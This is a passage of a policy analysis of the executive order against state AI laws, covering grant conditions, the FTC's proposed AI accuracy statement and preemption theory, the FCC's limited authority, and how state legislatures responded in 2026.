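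A recent case over transport grants involved similar arguments. Trump had ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Department of Transportation then required states that took its grants to help enforce immigration law. States sued, and in early November 2025 a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled against the department on three grounds. The BEAD statute would make at least two of those grounds harder to use against NTIA.

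| Why the transport conditions were unlawful | The matching argument against NTIA | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The department exceeded the power that Congress gave it | Congress set a formula and did not mention AI laws | 47 U.S.C. 1702(n) sharply limits court review of BEAD decisions |
| The conditions were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act | NTIA has no good evidence that AI laws harm broadband | 47 U.S.C. 1702(o) exempts BEAD decisions from that act |
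| The conditions violated the Spending Clause | The condition is new and unrelated to broadband | NTIA would say AI and broadband are related, and coercion is hard to prove |

The Administrative Procedure Act is the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, because it requires agencies to give sound reasons for their decisions. If states could not use it, they would lose their simplest argument. Under section 1702(n), as Bullock summarized it, a court hearing a suit under the BEAD statute can overturn NTIA's decision only if it resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct, so a sincere misreading of the law would not be enough.

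States may have a way around that limit. When a plaintiff claims that an agency acted outside its statute, courts sometimes hold that the claim does not arise "under" the statute, so the statute's limits on review do not apply. Bullock described this exception as narrow and thought both sides had plausible arguments. States could make a similar argument for their Spending Clause claim, since it rests on the Constitution.

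The Rhode Island ruling also comes from a single trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. When Bullock wrote, it was unclear whether higher courts would uphold it. He suggested that states might fare better on appeal because AI regulation divides the parties less than immigration does. But he added that the special limits in the BEAD statute could outweigh this.

States have little to challenge until NTIA acts. A state that sued now could lose for suing too early, as the Justice Department did in Michigan. Even a state that expected to win might wait years for money that NTIA had refused it, and Bullock thought that prospect alone could discourage some AI bills.

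### Other federal grants

The order's second funding threat, the review of discretionary grants, covers far more money. Agencies have some freedom to choose who receives these grants. Bullock estimated that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year and that more than a quarter of it is discretionary. That is over $250 billion a year, compared with $21 billion in total for BEAD.

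Agencies could probably tie only a small part of this grant money to state AI laws. Congress created most of these grants for purposes such as roads or policing and never suggested that a state's AI laws should affect them. A condition on AI laws might be easier to defend where a statute gives the agency very broad discretion or the grant concerns technology. Each program would need its own legal analysis.

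States would generally have a stronger case over these grants than over BEAD. The Administrative Procedure Act covers most grant programs, and few have a limit on court review like the one in section 1702(n). The Rhode Island ruling is therefore a closer precedent for these grants than for broadband money. But a state might have to fight several agencies at once, and a governor might prefer to sign an agreement not to enforce an AI law while a grant runs.

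No agency appears to have publicly denied a state a grant over an AI law. This is weaker evidence of inaction than NTIA's missed deadline, because the order set no date for the agencies' grant reviews and did not require agencies to publish them. An agency could have finished its review without announcing it, and a state might learn of a new condition only when it applied for a grant.

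## The FTC and FCC theories for displacing state laws

Trump's order also told two regulators to look for federal rules that could displace state AI laws. A judge who finds that a state law conflicts with a federal statute does not have to weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce. A convincing argument from either regulator would therefore let the administration challenge state laws without relying on the commerce clause claims it is likely to lose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has published a proposed argument. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has promised to open a proceeding but does not appear to have done so.

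### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (unrelated to section 5 of the order) bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a test the FTC set out in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The conduct must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comments on the proposal. The company's motive does not matter, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*.

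The FTC has already used this test against AI companies. It acted against DoNotPay for suggesting that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado for overstating how well its software detected AI-written text. In each case the FTC compared a specific claim about a product with what the product could do. The new proposal deals with how companies steer their systems' answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) described this as a departure from the agency's earlier AI work.

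### The FTC's argument

The order gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to issue its statement. That month TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, urged the agency to ask for public comment first, and on 1 July the commissioners voted 2–0 to do so. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41,638), with comments due by the end of the month.

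The FTC starts from what users expect, arguing that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the agency relied on, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cited a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not check AI answers further.

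The FTC reasons that a company misleads users who expect accuracy when it secretly steers a system toward some other aim. Its main example is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in a factual answer while marketing the model as aiming for the best answer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices, not with errors caused by technical limits, such as a wrong date from a model built to be accurate.

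Next, the FTC argues that a company cannot excuse deception by saying that a state law required it. Even opponents of the proposal accept this, because a state cannot permit a company to break federal law. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is therefore preempted. It names Colorado's AI law as an example, and adds in a footnote that the version legislators passed in May 2026 "poses many of the same concerns" as the one they repealed.

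The claim about users' expectations has some support. The national security think tank FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for medical and financial advice. Sayyed (2026), who partly supported the proposal, agreed with the FTC that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. Even the State Attorneys General (2026) who opposed the proposal agreed that consumers value accurate answers and rely on what AI companies tell them.

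But the FTC has little evidence that users expect every AI system to put accuracy first. Three advocacy groups made this point in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). The FTC cited no consumer surveys or complaints, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. The groups also pointed out that "safe" and "truth-seeking" are different promises. Customers who choose between Claude and Grok may know that their makers have different aims.

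"Accuracy" is also hard to define for a chatbot. A program that checks scans for tumors is right or wrong about each scan, but a request for advice about a marriage has no single correct answer. The three groups added that every chatbot is steered. After a model learns patterns from text, its developers train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better, and without that step it would be of little use. The FTC could answer that it objects only to hidden aims, and that companies may steer their models as they like if they are open about it. It would still have to decide which aims are surprising enough to need disclosing, and it admitted that the line "may be difficult to draw".

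In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Kevin Moriarty (2026), a lawyer who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC, found a further problem in the agency's own precedents. The *International Harvester* case concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel. The FTC refused to treat the maker's silence about the danger as deception, because almost any silence could then be deceptive. Instead, it found the maker's conduct unfair because of the injuries. The FTC's AI proposal relies on deception alone, so the agency has to find an implied promise of neutrality in fairly general advertising.

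### What a company would have to disclose

A company could avoid liability by telling users what its system puts ahead of accuracy, without changing the system. The FTC would not accept a line in the terms of service as sufficient, or a single notice that later advertising contradicted. The further a system departed from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) advised clients that they would have to make such disclosures repeatedly.

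The FTC did not provide model wording. Arnold & Porter asked in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) whether a company could simply state that its system was designed to comply with the law, including discrimination law. If the FTC accepted that statement, its proposal would hardly affect state AI laws, since a company could display the statement beside every answer and keep complying with those laws.

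The three advocacy groups suggested that companies publish their system prompts. These already exist in writing, so a company would not have to describe its own values. Publishing them would work for a company that steers its model through the prompt, but it would not reveal aims that developers build in during training, as those at the company in the FTC's main example do.

### A hiring tool with and without disclosure

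Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by how well they are likely to perform. The tool recommends far more men than women, and the company worries about liability under a state discrimination law. It adjusts the tool to narrow the gap, and its tests show that the new rankings predict performance slightly less well. (Whether federal employment law allows the adjustment is a separate question.)

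If the company keeps advertising "the most accurate ranking available" without mentioning the change, employers are paying for something they do not get. The FTC would have a good case, even under its older, narrower approach, because the advertisement contains a specific claim that is no longer true. The company could not use the state law as a defense.

Now suppose the company tells employers, in a notice beside each ranking, that it has adjusted the results to reduce differences between men and women and that the adjustment makes them slightly less accurate. The tool and the state law are the same, but the company has not misled employers, so it has obeyed both laws.

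| What the company does | What it tells employers | Deceptive under the FTC's theory? | Could the company obey both laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap | Nothing, and it advertises the most accurate ranking | Yes | Yes, by disclosing the change |
| Gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap | A clear notice beside each ranking | No | Yes |
| Narrows the gap by dropping a factor that did not predict performance | Nothing | Probably not, since the rankings are at least as accurate | Yes |
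| Gives up some accuracy under a state law that also forbids disclosure | Nothing | Yes | No |

The two laws conflict only in the last row, where the state forbids the company from telling employers about the change. The FTC has not identified any state law like that. Colorado's new law promotes openness by requiring developers to document their systems for the businesses that use them, and requiring those businesses to notify the people affected.

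The third row matters because the FTC tends to assume that a fairer system must be less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes this. A tool trained on a company's past hiring may have learned the managers' preferences as well as the signs of a good worker, and correcting for those preferences can improve its predictions.

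A notice to employers might not be enough for the FTC. Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as also covering people on whom a company uses an AI system, such as employees, so job applicants might need to be told about the adjustment too. Colorado's required notice may not go into that much detail, but a company could add a sentence to it, and the state would have no reason to object.

### Whether state laws stand in the way of Section 5

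When Congress has not expressly displaced state law, a challenger can show that a state law conflicts with federal law in two ways. One is to show that nobody could comply with both. As the hiring example suggests, disclosure nearly always makes it possible to comply with both, and Moriarty thought the FTC had implicitly accepted this. The other is to show that the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC appears to rely on this looser standard.

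The only case it cites on preemption is *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on how gas pipeline companies raised money. Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over the interstate gas business, including tools to examine pipeline companies' finances. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban on deceiving and mistreating consumers, and states have similar bans. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* notes that the FTC often works with states to enforce consumer protection law and that the courts' presumption against preemption also favors the states.

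Ferguson used to be skeptical of this kind of argument. As Virginia's solicitor general, he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine", according to Moriarty, who suspected that these doubts explain the proposal's cautious wording. The FTC wrote that a state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts with a Federal regulatory scheme", which is true of any state law and leaves open whether a conflict exists.

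Arnold & Porter suggested that the FTC might make a stronger case by arguing that a state law making developers liable for unequal outcomes encourages them to alter their systems in ways that are hard to explain fully to users. Such a law may therefore lead to more deception, even if it does not require any. But many laws give companies a reason to mislead people. A higher minimum wage might tempt a restaurant to hide a new charge in its bills, but nobody thinks Section 5 displaces minimum wage laws. The FTC can sue the restaurant, and it could also sue an AI company that hid a change to its product.

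The FTC's description of Colorado's law is also open to question. The agency is concerned that developers could be liable when their customers use AI to discriminate, and might distort their systems to protect themselves. The three advocacy groups replied that the new law only divides responsibility in cases brought under existing discrimination law. A developer is responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to by contract. A developer could still feel some pressure to change a product it sells for hiring, but the maker of a general chatbot would have little reason to change the chatbot's answers about history. The FTC's concern fit the repealed law better, although that law also covered only unlawful discrimination.

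The civil liberties group EPIC reversed the FTC's argument in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It argued that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company that ignored those laws would be deceiving them. EPIC cited a poll in which 75 percent of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll measured support for such rules, not what people believe about the products they already use.

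EPIC's argument from the other half of Section 5, the ban on unfair practices, is more persuasive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC found that the company's facial recognition system had harmed customers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino people, and faulted it for failing to test the system's accuracy. State laws that require companies to test AI for discrimination can help prevent this kind of harm, so it would be odd for Section 5 to displace them.

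### What a policy statement can do

In a policy statement, an agency explains how it reads the law and plans to enforce it, but the statement does not bind companies or states. The three advocacy groups noted that the Supreme Court has refused to treat such documents as law. Judges would give the FTC's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

The FTC can displace some state laws by adopting a formal rule. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how the agency banned certain harsh debt collection practices in the 1980s that some states explicitly allowed. Lenders sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited preemption to direct conflicts. Trump did not ask the FTC for a rule on AI, which would take much longer. Even with a rule, the agency would need to show that Congress had given it the power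 to set standards for AI output.

EPIC and the three groups therefore make a strong point that a policy statement cannot preempt anything. But this does not fully answer the FTC's argument that Section 5 itself displaces state laws that require deception. A court could set aside any such law with or without an FTC statement. The FTC's larger problem is that it has not found a state law that requires deception.

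The statement could still influence companies. The FTC could investigate a company that adjusted its system to comply with a state law, and an investigation is expensive even if the company eventually wins. For this reason, EPIC thought the proposal would discourage companies from obeying state AI laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advised companies to check whether complying with state laws could affect what users expect from their models. For most companies, adding a disclosure would be much safer than ignoring a state law.

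The proposal could also increase regulation, contrary to the order's aim. Moriarty pointed out that users might just as reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring advertisers, or to use their personal information only for the purpose for which they shared it. A future FTC could use the same theory to bring cases over those expectations, even if courts never accepted the preemption argument.

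The statement was still not final on 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast called it a "proposed agency statement", and no court had ruled on its preemption theory. The FTC has given a version of the explanation the order required but has not formally adopted it.

### Free speech limits on the FTC

The First Amendment gives less protection to advertising than to other speech, and none to misleading advertising. The FTC's power over deception depends on that difference. TechFreedom (2026) objected that the agency had not explained how it could use this power against how companies steer their models. The three advocacy groups compared the proposal to a rule for newspapers. Most newspapers promise to report the truth, but a federal agency could not force one to either change its coverage or print a warning that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy.

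The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating companies' claims about their chatbots rather than the chatbots' answers. Moriarty read the proposal the same way, despite its language about ideology. On that reading, the FTC could sue a company that advertised a politically neutral chatbot but secretly trained it to favor one party. Suing a company that had made no such promise would be harder, because the FTC would have to infer a promise and judge the chatbot's answers against it.

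Forcing a company to publish a disclaimer raises a separate problem. Courts let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A notice that a hiring tool's rankings have been adjusted to reduce differences between men and women would probably qualify, but a notice that a chatbot puts "ideological objectives" ahead of the truth probably would not, because the company may sincerely believe its answers are true.

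The FTC's choice of examples makes its position harder to defend, because "historical injustices" and "equity" are concerns of the political left, and the government may not single out one side's views for punishment. The three groups wrote that, by contrast, the FTC had never investigated xAI over incidents like the one in which its chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

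xAI's free speech claim against Colorado also causes trouble for the FTC, because it relies on the same Supreme Court decision about social media that the three groups cite. If a judge accepted that claim against Colorado, AI companies could use it against the FTC as well.

Ferguson previously took a narrower view of the FTC's power over chatbots. He dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. Around the same time, three states accused Snap of calling the chatbot safe for teenagers when it gave them advice on hiding alcohol and drugs. Moriarty found the dissent hard to reconcile with the new proposal. However, the complaint against Snap is not public, and Ferguson may have objected to something specific in it.

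### The FCC proceeding

The order gives the FCC a more ambitious task than it gives the FTC. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, must open a proceeding to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The obvious candidates for replacement are state laws that make developers publish safety plans or report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53. The standard could also affect laws on disclosing training data.

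Carr welcomed the assignment. The day after Trump signed the order, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that the FCC would open the proceeding. When a member of Congress later asked Carr whether federal agencies had the authority to preempt state AI laws, he replied that the order called for an FCC proceeding and that the agency would hold one. "We're open-minded on where that goes," he said, according to FedScoop. In that exchange, he did not name a statute that would let the FCC act.

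The FCC's 90-day deadline has not started running because it depends on the Commerce Department's missing list. The order does not explain this sequence, but it makes practical sense because the FCC would need to know which state laws its standard might replace. Carr could still open a proceeding before the list appears, since the order sets only a deadline.

He does not appear to have done so. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast described the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year as the executive order, a legislative framework and the FTC's proposal. The publication covers the FCC closely and would probably have included a proceeding on AI models if there had been one. Even after opening a proceeding, the FCC normally has to propose a rule, take public comments and vote before the rule can bind anyone, and opponents can then challenge it in court.

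### Whether the FCC has any power over AI

Congress created the FCC through the Communications Act of 1934 to regulate communication by wire and radio. The agency's authority covers telephone companies, broadcasters, cable systems and users of the airwaves. An AI model is software that people usually reach through a communications network, but the FCC does not regulate every service people reach that way. For example, it does not regulate online banking.

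The FCC does have some power over AI in communications. In 2024 it ruled that a federal law against robocalls covers calls with AI-generated voices, and it proposed that broadcasters disclose the use of AI in political advertisements. Carr, then a commissioner, voted against the advertising proposal. Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards* suggested that the order could change how radio stations disclose synthetic voices and deepfake audio. The FCC would have a stronger claim to authority there because it licenses the stations, but a disclosure rule for stations would not replace a state law on what AI developers disclose to the public.

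The FCC may rely on section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services. In September 2025, it opened an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks, in which it raised state AI laws. That December, EPIC and a group of state attorneys general filed comments opposing preemption. The FCC might have an argument against a state law that stopped a telephone company from using AI to manage its network. But it is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety plan prevents anyone from offering telephone service.

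Past court decisions are also against the agency. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that "an agency literally has no power to act, let alone pre-empt" state law unless Congress has given it that power. In 2010, a federal appeals court threw out an FCC order against Comcast, which had interfered with its customers' file sharing. The FCC had relied partly on an earlier policy statement about internet freedom, and the court held that such statements do not give an agency the power to regulate.

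A later dispute over net neutrality is an even closer parallel. When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2018, it also tried to stop states from adopting their own. The same appeals court upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but struck down the ban on state rules, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. Under that reasoning, the FCC could not preempt state AI laws unless it first showed that Congress had let it regulate AI models. In January 2025, another appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose net neutrality rules even on broadband providers, whose networks are much closer to the agency's traditional work than AI models are.

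If courts accepted that the FCC could set a disclosure standard, the number of state laws it displaced would depend on what the standard required. A developer that had to publish a short federal report could usually publish a longer one for California too. To stop states from requiring longer reports, the FCC would have to make its standard a maximum as well as a minimum, and show that Congress had allowed it to do so.

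## How Republican-led and Democratic-led states responded

Most legislatures finished their 2026 sessions before any federal agency had withheld money or displaced a state law under the order. They passed almost as many AI laws as in 2025, and Republican-led states did so about as often as Democratic-led ones. The White House did affect a few Republican bills on the largest AI models, through phone calls and a memo rather than lawsuits or grant conditions.

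### How many bills and laws

Trackers define AI bills differently, but none shows a clear decline. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by 20 March, compared with just over 1,000 in all of 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, put the total at more than 1,500 as most sessions were ending. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum also saw an increase over 2025, including in bills from Republicans, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

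The number of new laws fell slightly, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), which compared the two years using data from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted by 1 July | 121 | 109 |
| States that had enacted one by 1 July | 39 | 29 |
| Companion chatbot laws in Republican-led states | 0 (full year) | 8 (by 1 July) |
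| Companion chatbot laws in Democratic-led states | 2 (full year) | 6 (by 1 July) |

The legislative calendar explains much of the drop from 39 states to 29. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) noted that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2026. Ten other states without a new AI law were still in session on 1 July, and only seven states had met and adjourned without enacting one.

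The legislative calendar also distorts the comparison between parties. By July, 14 of the 23 states under full Republican control (61 percent) had enacted an AI law, compared with 11 of the 16 under full Democratic control (69 percent). Three of the Republican states (Texas, Montana and North Dakota) had no session, and excluding them raises the Republican share to 14 of 20, or 70 percent.

Babwah Brennen also checked whether states with more broadband money at stake had held back. States with a new AI law averaged $742 million in BEAD funding, and the others averaged $921 million. Two large states account for the gap. California was still in session and seemed likely to pass an AI law, while Texas, which has about $3.3 billion, had no legislative session. If California joins the first group and Texas drops out, the averages become about $780 million and $745 million.

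The histories of individual bills are better evidence of the order's effect than these counts, which can't show what states would have done without it. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* shows that the number of bills roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, so modest growth in 2026 could be a slowdown. A law also counts the same whether or not its sponsor weakened it under federal pressure, and nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to file.

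### Utah's transparency bill

The best-documented case of federal pressure is in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), applied mainly to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. It required these developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer whose chatbot was likely to attract minors and had at least a million monthly users also needed a child protection plan.

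The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January. The full House took it up on 5 February but "circled" it, setting it aside without a vote. On 12 February the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gave no legal argument and did not mention the order or Utah's $317 million broadband grant.

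Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the memo came days before the House majority leader moved to circle the bill. The bill's history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the motion came first, so the memo cannot have caused the delay, though earlier conversations with White House officials might have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the story on 15 February, reported that officials had urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward. A source said that one official had told him no change would be enough.

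HB 286 died without a House vote when the session ended on 6 March, although the committee had backed it unanimously, it appropriated no money, and the House had a month left to vote on it. Companies may have lobbied against it in private. Fiefia said afterward that he would work with "industry and stakeholders" on a new version, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. But when House Speaker Mike Schultz discussed the bill with reporters, he said he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security (Utah News Dispatch, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, 2026).

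It is not clear what those concerns were. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned them but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). HB 286 let companies withhold information from their published documents to protect national security. It also required them to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they used internally, and that requirement may have seemed more sensitive.

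Federal pressure is therefore the most likely reason HB 286 failed. But as far as the public record shows, that pressure did not depend on the order's legal threats. Opposition from a Republican White House was apparently enough to stop the bill once Republican leaders in Utah learned of it.

Another of Fiefia's bills failed without any reported federal opposition. HB 438 would have required companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. Schultz supported it and the House passed it 68–1, but the Senate rejected it 15–12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Utah enacted a different AI bill that month, HB 276, which had two Republican sponsors.

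### Florida's divided Republicans

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, dismissed Trump's order within days, saying, "An executive order can't block the states" (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*). He wanted the legislature to pass SB 482, an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and limited the use of AI in elementary schools (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). Companies that broke the rules would usually have had 45 days to fix the problem before facing fines of $50,000.

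The Florida Senate passed the bill 35–2 on 4 March, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, did not bring it to a vote. He said the federal government should handle AI and that the White House and the Florida House had both been clear about this, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). DeSantis tried again in a special session that opened on 28 April. The Senate approved the bill a second time, but the House refused to consider it. The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* reported that Perez pointed to Trump's order but said Florida would have to act if Congress did not.

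Perez cited the order more directly than other Republican leaders who blocked AI bills, but it probably did not change his mind. The White House contacted him and his staff about opposing the bill, according to The Daily Signal, but a source close to the House leadership said he already opposed it. He was also in a long feud with DeSantis. On the day he turned away the AI bill, he also turned away the governor's proposal on vaccine exemptions, which was unrelated to the order.

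### Tennessee and Nebraska

Republicans in Tennessee and Nebraska introduced bills similar to HB 286. According to Axios' *Scoop* (9 April 2026), White House officials asked legislators in both states for changes, and some people familiar with the talks described the requests as pressure to weaken or drop the bills.

Tennessee State Senator Ken Yager, the sponsor of SB 2171, told a committee on 7 April that the White House had suggested an amendment to the bill in a phone call that morning. He said the bill now regulated "only chatbots" and not companies that merely develop frontier models.

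StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* describes several changes but could not establish which came from the White House. The narrowed bill covered only chatbots with at least a million monthly users and $25 million in annual revenue, exempted those used for customer service or in video games, and defined catastrophic risk more narrowly. StateScoop still described the bill as requiring safety plans from frontier developers, so it is unclear how much Yager conceded.

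The bill failed despite the changes. The Tennessee House passed its version 94–0 on 16 April, but the Senate sent SB 2171 back to a committee, and it was dead by 24 April. The industry had opposed it throughout. In written testimony in March, the trade group NetChoice (2026) cited Trump's order and warned that the Justice Department's task force might challenge the law. The bill's return to committee late in the session also left little time to pass it. Industry opposition, the threat of a federal challenge, or the lack of time could have stopped the bill. White House opposition is a less obvious explanation, since the White House had just suggested amendments.

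Tennessee legislators reduced a separate chatbot bill, SB 1700, to a study by a state advisory commission, as LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026) shows. The commission must examine proposed federal laws and whether state rules would raise free speech or interstate commerce problems, according to BillTrack50 (2026). These topics suggest that legislators were worried about a conflict with federal law, although legislatures also often order a study when they cannot agree on a bill.

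Nebraska's bill, LB 1083, came from State Senator Tanya Storer. At a hearing on 9 February she argued that it complied with Trump's order, because the order lets states protect minors. The Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered* records that the state attorney general's office supported the bill and that nobody testified against it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association later objected in a letter to Storer on 18 March (CCIA, 2026), and White House officials also sought changes that spring.

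The committee then replaced the entire text of LB 1083 with another senator's chatbot bill. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) does not explain why. The new text no longer applied to frontier developers as such, but it was much stricter on chatbot companies, an unexpected result if the White House wanted lighter regulation. It would have required these companies to put users' well-being ahead of profit and keep minors away from chatbots with human-like features, and it would have allowed users to sue them.

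The legislature dropped LB 1083 on 17 April, three days after the governor approved a milder chatbot law as part of LB 525. That law came largely from a bill by State Senator Eliot Bostar that did not let users sue. A state technology association had testified that Bostar's bill struck "a workable balance", and LB 525 passed 49–0. Nebraska's legislators therefore had an easier way to regulate chatbots, with support from local business, which explains why the strict replacement failed. It does not explain why the committee had removed Storer's frontier rules, and White House pressure remains a plausible cause of that removal.

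### Democratic-led states

Every White House contact that reporters uncovered in early 2026 was with a Republican-led state. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, suggested to The Daily Signal that the administration contacted these states because strong laws there would make it harder to propose a weak national standard. Democratic legislators also had less to lose by ignoring a call from Trump's staff.

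Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a bill on frontier AI models. When asked about Trump's threat, she told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Republican legislators also showed little deference to Trump, since the bill passed almost unanimously.

No Democratic governor or sponsor appears to have said publicly that the order led them to change a bill. Some may have changed bills because of it without saying so, since they would have little reason to admit it. Connecticut is a possible example. Its legislators protected whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, as California and New York had, but did not require those companies to assess risks or report serious incidents. Yet Connecticut also adopted rules for companion chatbots and limits on AI-driven pricing in 2026, which suggests its legislators were not very worried about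 federal penalties. Colorado narrowed its law, but its leaders had wanted to do that before Trump signed the order.

### Why both parties turned to chatbots and children

Early in the 2026 sessions, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By July, 14 states had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Most of these laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025.

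Connecticut and Washington State went further. Connecticut bars companion chatbots from interacting with minors unless the company programs them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage their child's use. Washington restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as imitating a romantic relationship, IAPP reported. The parties still differ on the details, with Republican-backed bills more often requiring companies to check users' ages and give parents more control.

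Gluck and colleagues reported in October 2025, before the order, that states were already turning to narrower bills. Governors of both parties had reasons to prefer such bills, and some had vetoed or blocked broader ones they thought would burden the industry. Reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots also gave legislators a specific harm to address. Fiefia told the Utah House about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family is suing OpenAI and says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

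The order's exemption for child safety may have added to this. It formally limits only the administration's proposal to Congress, but sponsors treated it as a wider promise. Storer relied on it in Nebraska. In Tennessee, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported both bills, told a state advisory council that SB 2171 fell within the administration's exemptions. Babwah Brennen thought the exemptions might have reduced the order's chilling effect, but said child safety and data centers would have attracted attention anyway.

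The White House's actions made the exemption hard to rely on. It opposed HB 286, which required child protection plans, and lobbied against Florida's bill, which was largely about children. An official nevertheless told The Daily Signal that the administration supports AI regulation that protects minors. NetChoice argued that the exemption would not cover Tennessee's bill either. In March the White House had recommended that Congress preserve states' "laws of general applicability" on protecting children, and NetChoice pointed out that a law written only for chatbots is not generally applicable.

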